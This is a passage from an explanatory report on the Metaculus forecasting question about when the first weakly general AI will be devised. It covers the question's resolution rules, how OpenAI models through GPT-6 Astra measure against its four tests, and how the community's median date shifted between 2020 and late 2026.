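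A vote among experts can still be more predictable than the alternatives. The creator of the Manifold market had promised to resolve it to "yes" if he believed that a system qualified as weak AGI and most industry experts agreed. One trader asked whether that could happen if nobody had run the Loebner-style test but experts thought a system would pass it. The creator repeated his rule. Another trader asked what would happen if experts called a system weak AGI even though it definitely could not solve Montezuma's Revenge, and got no clear answer. The creator expected a weak AGI but was betting on "no" because he doubted that the experts would recognise it as one. Metaculus's panel at least has to judge a system against four written criteria, and can't just vote on whether it deserves the label.

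### The date of the answer

Once Metaculus accepts a system, the question resolves to the first day on which somebody publicly described the system "and its capabilities" in a talk, press release, paper or similar report. The system only has to be "subsequently judged" to qualify, so Metaculus may make that decision years later.

Suppose that a research group tests GPT-6 Astra in March 2027 and publishes four passes, which the panel accepts in May. The answer would most likely be 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched the model, so a forecast of May 2027 would be wrong even though it matched the date of the ruling. If the group had instead tested GPT-4.5 and it had passed all four tests, the answer would be February 2025, even if nobody had realised at the time that it could pass.

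The phrase "its capabilities" is ambiguous. On a narrow reading, the report has to cover the abilities that the four tests measure, so the parts of a launch announcement about software engineering or cybersecurity would not be enough, and the date might be that of the test results in March 2027. The earlier date fits the wording better, because a report that already included all four passes would hardly need a judgement afterwards. But if Astra can play the game only with a software harness that somebody wrote months after the launch, and the panel regards that harness as part of the system, then the system didn't exist on 3 September.

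### The candidates

The table compares four OpenAI models with the criteria. "Untested" means there is no known result under the question's conditions, even if the model did well on something similar.

| System | Turing test | Winograd | SAT mathematics | Montezuma's Revenge | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not met: judges caught it in longer tests | Not met: 87.5% | Untested: scored 700, but not from page images | Untested | Met: explains its answers |
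| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Untested: fooled lay judges for five minutes | Untested | Untested from page images | Untested | Met: explains its answers |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Untested | Untested | Untested from page images | Untested: played level 3, but no list of rooms | Met: one model talks, sees and plays |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (by November 2026) | Untested | Untested | Untested from page images | Untested | Met: same kind of model |

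None of the 16 cells for the four tests is a pass. Two are failures, both for a model from 2023, and the other 14 are gaps in the evidence, nearly all because nobody has run the test and published the result. The last column is the only one that today's models fill easily. A modern language model explains its answers without being asked, so people who deny that the question has been met now have little reason to rely on the unified clause. In 2020 that clause was probably the most demanding part of the question.

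Some of these gaps matter more than others. Astra could almost certainly score 600 on a school mathematics exam, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Astra very probably clears the Winograd threshold too, though by a smaller margin. Whether it passes the game test depends on whether it was shown only the screen and whether it would visit every room if told to. The Turing test is the most uncertain of the four, because the result depends on the judges and because companies train their models to be helpful assistants rather than to pass for a person.

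Small doubts about each test add up. Someone who is 90% sure that Astra would pass each of the four tests, and who treats the tests as independent, should be only

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

sure that it would pass all of them. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because a model that is strong in one area is usually strong in others. But it would still be lower than for any single test.

A model from another company may also be the first to qualify. Live Science notes that Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on Artificial Analysis's independent index of general reasoning. None of the other companies' models is known to have taken the four tests under the question's conditions.

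### The argument that the question is already met

In a post on X on 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick made the best-known count of how many tests had been passed. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports the post, though its title misspells Metaculus and calls the forecast a bet. In Mollick's view, GPT-4.5 had passed the equivalent of a Loebner test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge, and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Smith (2026), in *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, an article labelled as AI-generated, also quotes Mollick's remark that the AI companies "could do the funniest thing right now". Smith takes this to mean that one of them could complete the list if it worked on the game.

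The obvious objection to the count is that it includes three different models. GPT-3 could read only text, so it could not have taken the exam from images of the pages or seen the temple in Montezuma's Revenge. The Winograd and Turing passes are also doubtful in themselves. Blockchain.News itself cautions that the evidence varies by test and that readers should check it against the original evaluations.

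However, Mollick has a good answer to the first objection. The three models come from one company, and each was more capable than the one before. If GPT-4 could do the mathematics, GPT-4.5 almost certainly could too, and it makes little sense to ignore a pass just because nobody repeated an easy test on the newer model. Most people think about progress in AI this way, and they are usually right.

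A newer model doesn't always keep its predecessor's abilities. Live Science, citing Artificial Analysis, reports that Astra, the newer flagship, did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. Training a model harder on some skills can weaken others. This hardly matters for the SAT, where the margin is so wide, but it might for the Winograd test, where the margin is a few points, and it certainly might for the imitation of a person. An older model's pass is good evidence that a newer one would pass too, but it doesn't replace testing the newer model.

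koratkar goes further than Mollick and considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020. The argument runs as follows. GPT-3 and Agent57 showed "considerable and uncanny generality" that year despite their limits. The difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge was never the complexity of the game. Earlier programs couldn't predict its rare rewards because they had no model of the world, and newer systems learn one from ordinary data. What remains is engineering. The question stays open, koratkar thinks, because the wording has to be precise for forecasters to get a fair result, and because it requires one system to learn one very difficult game in under 100 hours.

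The weak point is the year, 2020. GPT-3 could write and Agent57 could play Atari games, but they were separate, unconnected programs. When Aguirre explained the word "unified", he described the spirit of his question as one system that applies to many problems. GPT-3 and Agent57 fail that standard, because he excluded cobbled-together machines and these two programs lacked even a switch to join them.

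The argument for resolving the question by its spirit is much stronger for the models of 2026. Astra is a single model that converses, reads documents, does advanced mathematics and plays video games from a description of its task. If Aguirre had seen it in January 2020, he would very likely have called it weakly general. But forecasters gave probabilities for four conditions, not for his impression, and resolving the question by its spirit would be unfair to people who predicted a later date because they had read the conditions carefully. The main reason not to resolve it this way is that forecasting needs precise criteria, which koratkar accepts.

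People who agree that the question is nearly met still disagree about what is missing. Mollick and koratkar name the Atari game. One trader on the Manifold market thought that only the Turing test and unification remained, and called the former "beyond trivial". Another then pointed out that nobody had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree. A third bet on "no" because of both the game and the unification requirement. A demonstration with one model would settle this inexpensively, using a few hundred pages of text, one old exam, four judges and a computer that can run an Atari emulator for a week.

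### What OpenAI has claimed for Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to announcing AGI at the launch of Astra. He told journalists on 3 September 2026 that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." His remarks could be taken for the developers' statement that the rules call for.

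Brockman's remark falls short in several ways. He was guessing how people would see the matter later, and his "might" was tentative. He was also using a different standard. Business Standard cites OpenAI's charter, in which AGI means systems that act with great autonomy and surpass people at most work of economic value. That definition is far more ambitious than Metaculus's four tests in most respects, but meeting it wouldn't guarantee passing them. A system could do most paid work better than people and still be identified as a machine by a suspicious judge within 25 minutes, because hardly any job involves pretending to be human. Business Standard also notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

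The announcement itself is closer to what the rules require, since OpenAI makes confident claims in it about an existing system. The claims cover computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and the scores are for FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, a test of hacking skills. None of these is one of the four tests. That doesn't suggest that Astra would fail them, because OpenAI has no commercial reason to mention the SAT when it has just reported 98% on research mathematics.

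The ARC-AGI-3 result is the most relevant of the three, because those games also require a player to work out unfamiliar rules. With the harness that kept its reasoning, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players, according to Live Science. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". His reason was that a high score on a closed set of tasks doesn't show how a system copes with an open-ended world. The same applies to Metaculus's question, so a system can meet its criteria without showing that it can cope with such a world.

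OpenAI could settle the question with one sentence naming the four conditions and stating that Astra meets them. Neither OpenAI nor any other developer is known to have made such a statement.

### The status of the question

Metaculus still listed the question as open in June 2026, with 617 comments and about 1,700 forecasters. In a later copy of its list, most likely from that summer, the question had 682 comments, about 1,800 forecasters and a live community prediction. Both listings probably predate Astra's launch in September.

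As of December 2026, there is no known resolution, ruling by Aguirre's panel, or comment from the administrators on Astra's run through Montezuma's Revenge. But the question was last confirmed open several months ago, so Metaculus may have acted since. The page for question 3479 lists its current status.

The panel votes only when people dispute a particular system, so the silence about Astra's run isn't a rejection. Krug's video concerned only one test, so there may have been nothing to vote on. The question could still resolve in 2027 with a date in September 2026.

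## How the median date moved from 2020 to 2026

The median date for the first weakly general AI has ranged from October 2025 to 2050. Its path was less direct than the fall from the 2040s to the late 2020s that people often describe. The median had already reached 2032 in August 2020, seven months after the question opened. It then climbed back into the 2040s, fell sharply from April 2022 until the months after the release of GPT-4, and has changed direction several times since.

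The early values come mostly from people who wrote down the date they saw on Metaculus, and the later ones from saved copies of the question's web page. Someone who reads a date off an old chart can easily be a year out, and a saved copy sometimes shows numbers from before the day it was saved.

### Down to 2032 and back up to the 2040s

In early 2020, when only about 20 people had answered, the median was around 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That was late compared with the views of people in the field. In February 2020, Karen Hao reported in Technology Review, as quoted by New Savanna, that half of OpenAI's employees expected AGI, probably a harder target, within 15 years. But with so few answers, a handful of newcomers could move the median by years, so the 2050 figure is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

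By August 2020, the median had dropped to 2032. Greg Colbourn gave this value in an April 2022 comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, and another commenter gave the same year for November 2020. Astral Codex Ten gives 2033 for an unspecified date in 2020. All three are retrospective readings of the same chart, so a one-year difference is unsurprising.

GPT-3 is the obvious explanation for this fall, though the timing is the only evidence for it. OpenAI published its paper on the model in May 2020, in the middle of the fall. GPT-3 could write fluent text and scored close to 90% on the original Winograd set. But the fall could also reflect Agent57, the Atari program DeepMind had announced at the end of March, or the growth in the number of forecasters from a very low base. Colbourn and the others gave no reason for it.

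Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives the first full account of the forecast. The median was 2036, with a lower quartile of 2029 and an upper quartile of 2059. Forecasters gave a 10% chance that the event would happen within a few years and a 10% chance that it was more than a century away. The middle half of the probability covered 30 years, so the median could move a long way even if forecasters changed their views only slightly.

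By October 2021 the median date had moved to 2047, fifteen years later than in November 2020. Colbourn asked whether this was because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, but none of the other commenters answered. People rarely mention this rise, although it was larger than the well-known fall of the following spring.

The common statement that the median was once in the 2040s is therefore correct for the period from some time in 2021 to early April 2022. That period is a convenient starting point, though, because the median was 2032 in both November 2020 and late April 2022, and comparing those two dates shows no change.

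### April 2022

On 12 April 2022, the median was 2036, about six years earlier than it had been shortly before. By 18 April it had moved to 2033, and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. New Savanna recorded a median of November 2032 on the afternoon of 19 April and 30 January 2032 on 21 April. The median had moved more than ten years earlier in a few weeks.

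A jump of about five months in a single afternoon looks dramatic, but the quartiles put it in proportion. A commenter on a forum post by Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, gave them on 20 April as 2026 and 2044, with the median at 2032. A quarter of the probability lay in the six years between the lower quartile and the median, so one percentage point was worth about

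$$\frac{6 \times 12}{25} \approx 3 \text{ months}.$$

On that part of the curve, a shift of less than two percentage points was enough to move the median by five months.

Alexander named three advances that had come out in the previous three weeks:

- DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that draws pictures from a written description.
- PaLM, Google's new language model.
- Chinchilla, a paper and model from DeepMind, which suggested that developers had been training language models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power.

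Chris Leong, who wrote the post of 12 April, also thought recent papers had probably caused the move. Only PaLM relates directly to the four tests, through its score on WinoGrande. DALL-E 2 can't take any of them. Chinchilla may have mattered more than either, because it implied faster progress for every later language model, but forecasters would have had to work out that implication.

Alexander wasn't convinced by his own list, because none of the three advances seemed to him a bigger step than the first DALL-E or GPT-3. He counted four or five equally exciting advances in the past decade, and found it strange that these three had cut the remaining time from about 20 years to about 10.

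Alexander's other explanation was a change of mood. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent his career warning about dangerous AI, wrote on LessWrong at the start of April that he now expected dangerous AI fairly soon and thought it would probably kill everyone. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, and an earlier debate there between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. Alexander said the new post contained hardly any new claims about timing, but its emotional tone affected readers much more strongly. He said he was "kind of panicky" himself and didn't know whether panic moves forecasts.

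A third possibility is that new forecasters lowered the median. The number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in the month before 12 April, and about 60 of the newcomers arrived in the last few days. One commenter, Basil Halperin, pointed out that the median could have fallen because existing forecasters changed their minds or because new ones with earlier dates joined. The site gives recent forecasts more weight, so about $\sqrt{n}$ new forecasts can substantially change the prediction of $n$ people, which is about 17 new forecasts for 284 people. The 70 newcomers could therefore have caused much of the move, but nobody published what they had forecast.

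Leong, Alexander and the commenters were all guessing why other people's forecasts had changed. None of them described changing their own forecast because of PaLM or Yudkowsky's post.

### From 2032 to 2025

On 19 June 2022, New Savanna reported a median of 9 January 2029, three years earlier than in April. DeepMind had presented Gato in May, and forecasters may well have noticed how closely it fitted the requirement of a unified system, but the blog does not explain the change. The median then moved slightly later, to 5 March 2029 on 22 June and 21 March 2029 on 3 July.

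OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nine days later, the median was 30 October 2027. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) concluded that ChatGPT hadn't made much difference. That was a reasonable guess, but the previous entry in its log was from July, so the log doesn't show how much of the change since then was due to ChatGPT. The median was already in 2028 at the end of October, so at least part of the change came before ChatGPT's release.

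The forecast moved more around GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, Leong reported that forecasters expected weakly general AI in "a little over two years", or around the middle of 2025. He called the news concerning and wondered whether it was the "fire alarm" that Yudkowsky had said would never come. The Decoder gives a forecast of January 2026, from a time when the question had 747 forecasters.

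The Decoder's article is undated but seems to come from the spring or early summer of 2023. It puts the median of "about a year ago" at October 2042, where it stood only until it fell in April 2022. Lifeboat's repost of the article, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), appeared on 18 July. According to the article's summary, the date had come forward by about 25 years in one year, but the two dates given for that year are only about 17 years apart. The 25-year figure roughly fits the change from the early 2020 median of 2050, or the move in the harder question about general AI.

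The earliest exact median, 18 October 2025, comes from *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, whose creator recorded it when he opened the market. He didn't say what day that was, but the value fits the months after GPT-4's release. Leong's rounded figure may stand for an even earlier median. The question had not resolved by 18 October 2025.

GPT-4 is the model most likely to have moved the forecast. OpenAI's report included two of the four tests, and GPT-4 scored well above the SAT threshold and just below the Winograd one. A forecaster who read the criteria could see that a large part of the task was nearly done. The Decoder also thought advances in language models were probably the reason the median fell, but this is a journalist's inference, and some of the fall since December may have been a delayed reaction to ChatGPT.

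| When | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | | About 20 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | | Comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | 2029 and 2059 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | | Comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | | | The Decoder |
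| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | 354 | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | | Astral Codex Ten |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2026 and 2044 | | Comment on Gaensbauer's post |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | | | New Savanna |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | | | New Savanna |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | | | New Savanna |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | | | Leong |
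| Spring or early summer 2023 | January 2026 | | 747 | The Decoder |
| Probably 2023 | 18 October 2025 | | | *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* |

### Two years later, then a second low

The next exact values come from saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Two of these copies show 1,516 and 1,523 forecasters. The total normally only grows as new people join, so it is a better guide to the copies' order than their storage dates. Both must therefore be older than a copy from 22 December 2024, which shows 1,531, and they probably date from the second half of that year.

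In the oldest of the three, the median was 12 November 2027, about two years later than in 2023, and the number of forecasters had doubled. Nobody seems to have remarked on the shift at the time, perhaps because it was gradual, at about a month every month. The median was still about three years away, roughly as far off as in the spring of 2023.

In the last days of 2024, the median moved about seven and a half months earlier, from 30 May 2027 in the copy of 22 December to 14 October 2026 in one saved eight days later. OpenAI had announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 December. Fifty forecasters joined the question between the two copies, bringing the total to 1,581, compared with 15 between the copy with 1,516 forecasters and that of 22 December. The timing strongly suggests that o3 prompted the shift, and the influx suggests that newcomers contributed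 to it, as in 2022. But the copies show only the totals, so that week's forecasters' reasons are unknown.

The new median was the second low in the question's history. The forecast date was a year later than at the first low, but it was only 21 months away on 30 December 2024, compared with more than two years away in the spring of 2023.

| When | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
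| Probably second half of 2024 | 12 November 2027 | 12 December 2025 and 22 June 2032 | 1,516 | Metaculus |
| Probably second half of 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 25 December 2025 and 30 March 2032 | 1,523 | Metaculus |
| By 22 December 2024 | 30 May 2027 | 29 October 2025 and 30 January 2031 | 1,531 | Metaculus |
| By 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 1 September 2025 and 8 May 2029 | 1,581 | Anthony's question on Metaculus |
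| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 9 January 2026 and 5 June 2030 | 1,674 | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | | About 1,700 | Anthony's question on Metaculus |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | | | Saved copy of the question |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | | | Saved copy of the question |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 and March 2032 | About 1,700 | Metaculus |
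| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | | About 1,800 | Metaculus's list of questions |
| By 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 | About 1,800 | Metaculus |

In every copy that shows the end of the timeline, between 1.5% and 2.3% of the probability lay beyond the year 2200, however much the median moved. A small part of the forecast seems unaffected by any news about AI.

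### The drift of 2025 and 2026

Between the end of 2024 and July 2026, a period of just under 19 months, the median moved 22 months later, and no single event stands out in that shift. Throughout the period, the median date was between about one and a half and just over two years away.

OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4, in August 2025, between the July copy and that of 31 August. The median moved only 13 days earlier between those copies. The fastest part of the drift came in the next two months, when the median moved about six months further into the future, reaching 17 October 2027 by the end of October. The copy showing this median can't be from before 29 October, because it links to news articles from that day.

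It also contains a rare set of reasons from users, who can propose "key factors" on Metaculus and vote on how each would affect the date. The top factor was a Chinese war against Taiwan, which users had marked as bringing the date forward, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Users had marked three serious developments as moving the date later: delays in connecting data centres to the power grid, along with export controls on chips; long-term contracts for computing power; and AI agents that can reliably carry out more than 50 steps in a row. The first makes sense, but the other two should bring the date forward. Another factor was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. These entries are the closest thing to stated reasons for the October value, but they explain very little about it.

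The gap between the lower and upper quartiles widened as the median moved later, from three years and eight months at the end of 2024 to more than five years in June 2026. By then the upper quartile had moved to March 2032, while the lower quartile was still less than five months away.

Forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had at the end of 2024, but they expected the first superintelligent AI to follow it sooner. On a related question about the number of months between the two, the median fell from 42.2 in the copy with 1,523 forecasters to 32.8 in October 2025.

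### The move forward in autumn 2026

The latest median is 3 September 2027, from a copy of Metaculus' list of questions saved on 26 October 2026. It is almost a year earlier than the median on 26 July. The middle half of the probability covered about three years and one month, the narrowest range in any of the saved copies. The question was still open and had gained 65 comments since 20 June, compared with 52 in the previous eight months.

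This copy, too, may show numbers from some weeks before it was saved, so they could predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. But they more likely date from late September or October. In that case, since the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a quarter of the probability lay on days that had already passed. That part of the forecast would reflect the view that a successful system had already come out, and Astra is the most obvious candidate.

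On the day of the launch, ARC Prize published Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, its collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Later in September, Joey Krug posted the video of Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge, the test that many people regarded as the last one missing. The video can account for only part of the change in the forecast, because the median for the harder question about general AI, which doesn't include the game, came forward by much more, from February 2033 in June to November 2030. Forecasters seem to have revised their views of AI progress in general, though none of them is on record as giving a reason.

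The median may have moved again since October. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, from November 2026, thezvi reported that several well-known forecasters had shortened their timelines after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They included Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. thezvi thought many of them were catching up with evidence that had been available for months. If so, the METR report was only part of the reason for their new dates. The forecasts concern systems that could fully automate AI research, and thezvi put the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Anyone who agrees would probably also give weakly general AI a good chance of arriving by then, although automating research doesn't require a system to pass for a person in conversation.

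## What the moves in the date do and do not show

Between 31 August 2025 and 26 July 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later, although AI improved a great deal in those eleven months. The passing of time alone would have moved the date even further, so the change does not show that forecasters had become more sceptical.

### Why the median moves when nothing happens

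Suppose someone expects a parcel on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday and thinks each day equally likely. The middle of their forecast is Tuesday. If nothing has come by Monday night, only Tuesday and Wednesday are left, so the middle moves to between those two days, even though the person has learned nothing bad about the courier.

The same happens to a forecast curve that runs over decades. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus users gave the event a 25% chance of happening by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. On 26 July 2026 the question was still open. If every day that has passed is ruled out, the new median follows in three steps:

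1. The first 25% had expired, along with part of the next 25%. The lower quartile was 198 days ago, and the old median came 465 days after it. If the probability was spread evenly between the two, another $25 \times 198/465 = 10.6$ points had expired, which makes 35.6% in total.
2. The remaining 64.4% becomes the whole forecast. Its middle is the point where the old curve had reached $35.6 + 64.4/2 = 67.8\%$.
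3. That point is 17.8 of the 25 percentage points from the old median to the upper quartile, which were 1,143 days apart. It falls about 815 days after 19 April 2027, in July 2029.

The actual median on 26 July 2026 was 23 August 2028, almost eleven months earlier. The table repeats the calculation for two other dates, always starting from the August 2025 curve.

| Date | Probability expired | Median if only time had passed | Actual median | Difference |
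|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2026 | 34% | May 2029 | 23 June 2028 | 11 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 36% | July 2029 | 23 August 2028 | 11 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 41% | November 2029 | 3 September 2027 | 26 months |

On this reckoning, forecasters were slightly more optimistic in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, and much more optimistic by October.

### How far to trust the calculation

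The straight lines between the quartiles are a simplification. The August curve was probably higher in 2027 than in 2030, which would put more of the probability soon after the old median, so the July 2029 date is probably too late. If the curve fell steadily from the old median to zero at the upper quartile, the new median would be the end of September 2028. That fall is too steep, because a quarter of the probability lay beyond the upper quartile, but the actual median was about five weeks earlier than even this date. The direction of the result is therefore fairly safe, but the estimate of eleven months is not.

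A bigger problem is the assumption that a day is ruled out once it passes without the question being resolved. The ruling can come long after the date it settles on, so a forecaster in July 2026 could reasonably believe that a model released that spring would turn out to qualify. Other users may not have changed their forecasts since 2025, leaving part of their probability on days that had passed.

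It takes surprisingly little of this to explain the whole difference. Let $p$ be the share of the July forecast that lay on past dates, and suppose that the rest followed the old curve. About 39% of the rest came before 23 August 2028, so the median falls on that day if

$$p + (1-p) \times 0.39 = 0.5,$$

which gives $p \approx 18\%$. The copy of 20 June 2026 fits this explanation quite well. With 18% on past dates, its lower quartile would have been around the end of September 2026, and with nothing on past dates it would have been May 2027. The actual lower quartile was 11 November 2026. The summer's apparent optimism may therefore be a mixture of old forecasts and a suspicion that a successful system was already out.

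This explanation doesn't work for October. It would require about 37% of the probability to be on past dates, but the lower quartile was 23 September, so only about 27% lay before 26 October. The upper quartile had also moved to 1 November 2029, seven months earlier than in August 2025. The passing of time can push a quartile later but never earlier, so either forecasters changed their predictions or the mix of forecasters changed.

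The mix of forecasters may have changed in the summer too. Their number rose from 1,674 in August 2025 to about 1,800 in July 2026. By the $\sqrt{n}$ rule of thumb, about 41 newcomers would have been enough to shift the median noticeably, and there were roughly three times that many. The saved copies don't show what the newcomers forecast.

Old forecasts are easier to see on a less popular question. By December 2024, 58 people had answered the question about a program learning Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes. Metaculus then showed a median of 27 July 2025 and a lower quartile of 4 August 2024, so a quarter of the probability lay on dates at least four months in the past, although nobody is known to have built such a program. By November 2025, four more people had answered and the median was 29 April 2026. It had moved nine months later in about eleven months, so it was still around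 half a year away.

### Moves that time can't explain

Expired probability moves the median much only when the forecast puts a lot of probability on the near future. In February 2021 the median was 2036, with quartiles of 2029 and 2059, and by October it was 2047. Even if 3% of the probability had expired in those eight months, the median would have moved by less than a year and a half. The other nine or ten years must have come from people changing their forecasts or from new people joining.

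The forecast date for the harder question about general AI also moved later throughout 2021. A commenter on Leong's March 2023 post found this puzzling, because important research in 2021 had supported the view that larger models keep getting better. Another commenter argued that most people couldn't tell a real advance from hype until they could try a model themselves, because AI companies and cryptocurrency scams had used the same breathless tone and IBM's Watson had not lived up to its publicity. If so, the median followed public access to AI more closely than research, and a jump in the forecast can come months after the progress that caused it.

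As the predicted date moved earlier in 2022 and 2023, some people extended the trend. In an addition to Leong's post, a straight line through the past medians of the harder question showed the predicted date moving earlier by 5.5 years per year. On that line, the predicted date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. A commenter who used only the forecasts since the start of 2022 got 16 years per year and an arrival date of 31 October 2023. Both dates passed, and in October 2026 the median for general AI was 8 November 2030.

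Extrapolating past moves in the median could not reliably predict later ones, whatever happened in AI. If forecasters knew that their median would be five years earlier in twelve months' time, they should move it now. A steady fall in the median means that they were repeatedly surprised, but it doesn't show that the next surprise will be in the same direction.

### What a forecaster has to predict

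A forecaster who gives a date for weakly general AI has to predict when a system that could pass the four tests will be public, whether someone will test it and publish the results (or its developers will vouch that it can pass), and whether Metaculus will accept the evidence under the question's wording.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a capable system will be public by the end of 2027. They give a 70% chance that such a system gets tested and an 80% chance that the ruling is favourable. Their probability for the end of 2027 is

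$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 34\%.$$

Now suppose a powerful model comes out and the forecaster raises the 60% to 80%. In the same week, the forecaster reads the administrators' note about adversarial judges and lowers the 80% for the ruling to 60%. The result is still 34%, so the forecast hasn't moved even though AI has improved and the forecaster has noticed.

A delay in testing doesn't change the date given to a system that passes. But people usually test the newest model, so a long delay probably means that a later system becomes the first to qualify. A delay also leaves more time for Metaculus to change the wording, or for the people who would have to make a ruling to lose interest.

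No Metaculus user is on record as moving their date later and explaining why. The best evidence is what people said when they argued for a late date or bet against an early one. In the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which stood at 29% at one point, the trader who cited the Atari game and the unification requirement mainly doubted AI's ability. So did another trader, who thought that language models did surprisingly well on tests but struggled in practice. He or she also thought that a very capable system might still be unconvincing when imitating a human. The market's creator, however, bet against it because of how he expected experts to rule.

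In mid-2024, people discussing Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI concentrated on the Metaculus question's tests and wording. The participant who cited the limit on SAT exams as an objection to the Metaculus date, then 2027, also cited the Turing test. Another explained that any mainstream chatbot would fail it, however clever, because a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and would get a stiff lecture. OpenAI could easily build a more human chatbot if it wanted to, but the test can't be passed until somebody builds one.

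That is a good point about who has to do the work, but the example is weaker than it looks. A person wouldn't explain how to make a chemical weapon either, and might joke or ask why the judge wants to know. The judge identifies the machine by the style of its refusal, and GPT-4.5's success when playing a shy 19-year-old suggests that a prompt can change that style.

Another commenter answered a complaint that the question was too easy by pointing out that nobody had produced a system that passed, although it already seemed possible. In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra is in much the same position.

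These comments suggest that doubts about testing and wording were at least as important as doubts about AI. The harder question, on general AI, also supports this. From October 2025 to June 2026, its median moved from June 2033 to February 2033, while the median for the weakly general system moved eight months later. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI progress, the harder date would probably have moved later too. However, forecasters had given the harder question much less chance of resolving in the near future, so time passing without a resolution would have moved its median less. In October 2025 its lower quartile was 13 October 2028, according to Metaculus. The passing of time therefore explains much of the contrast, and it is impossible to say how much the other reasons explain.

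Forecasters also cannot express the chance that Metaculus will close the question as ambiguous, because their curves cover only dates, with a small share for dates after 2200. Metaculus closed *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) this way. Its forecasters gave a 10.4% chance that the medal would come within four weeks of the question's opening, although the contest no longer had judges to award it. Someone who thinks the main question will also close as ambiguous can only guess a date or not forecast.

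### Whether anyone has a reason to forecast well

Metaculus scheduled the question to close on 1 January 2200. A user who expects weakly general AI in 2090 will probably never see their score, while one who expects it in 2028 may see it soon. Users who forecast early dates therefore have more reason to update their forecasts. Because the median gives recent forecasts more weight, it may be earlier than if everyone updated equally often.

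Not every Metaculus score rewards new forecasts. Metaculus calculates the spot score from the forecasts at a single moment, which for this question was 20 January 2020, two days after it opened. Later forecasts cannot improve a user's spot score. The older version of the site also described a score that builds up over time, with users earning points "up until the question resolution, but not afterwards".

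But the question can resolve before its closing date, as soon as Metaculus accepts a system. In the latest copy, the community gave a 50% chance to a resolution date before September 2027, which is soon enough to give forecasters a reason to care about their scores. Many people also forecast because they find the subject interesting, and this question, with 682 comments, gets more attention than most.

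The 30-minute question is a useful comparison because it is due to close in 2035, 165 years before the main question, yet its forecasts were still clearly out of date. It had 62 forecasters and 16 comments in November 2025, so the likelier reason is that few people cared about it. Bad incentives from the closing date are probably a small problem for the main question, though nobody has published how often its users update their forecasts.

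### The headline and the fine print

The most common criticism is that readers take "weakly general AI" to mean a machine as capable as a person. The Decoder reported in 2023 that Metaculus predicted "human-like AI by 2026". The person who reposted the article on the Lifeboat blog wrote that they still expected AGI in 2029 and superintelligence five years later. They were comparing their own date for AGI with a forecast of when an AI would pass four tests.

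Even people who write reports about AI have made this mistake. In one online discussion, an author who had cited the Metaculus date was surprised to learn that the criteria were narrower than AGI and asked whether to change the report. The commenter who had raised the problem advised a more careful statement, explaining that one may believe a system that passes the tests would be close to AGI in the ordinary sense, but that this needs an argument separate from the forecast.

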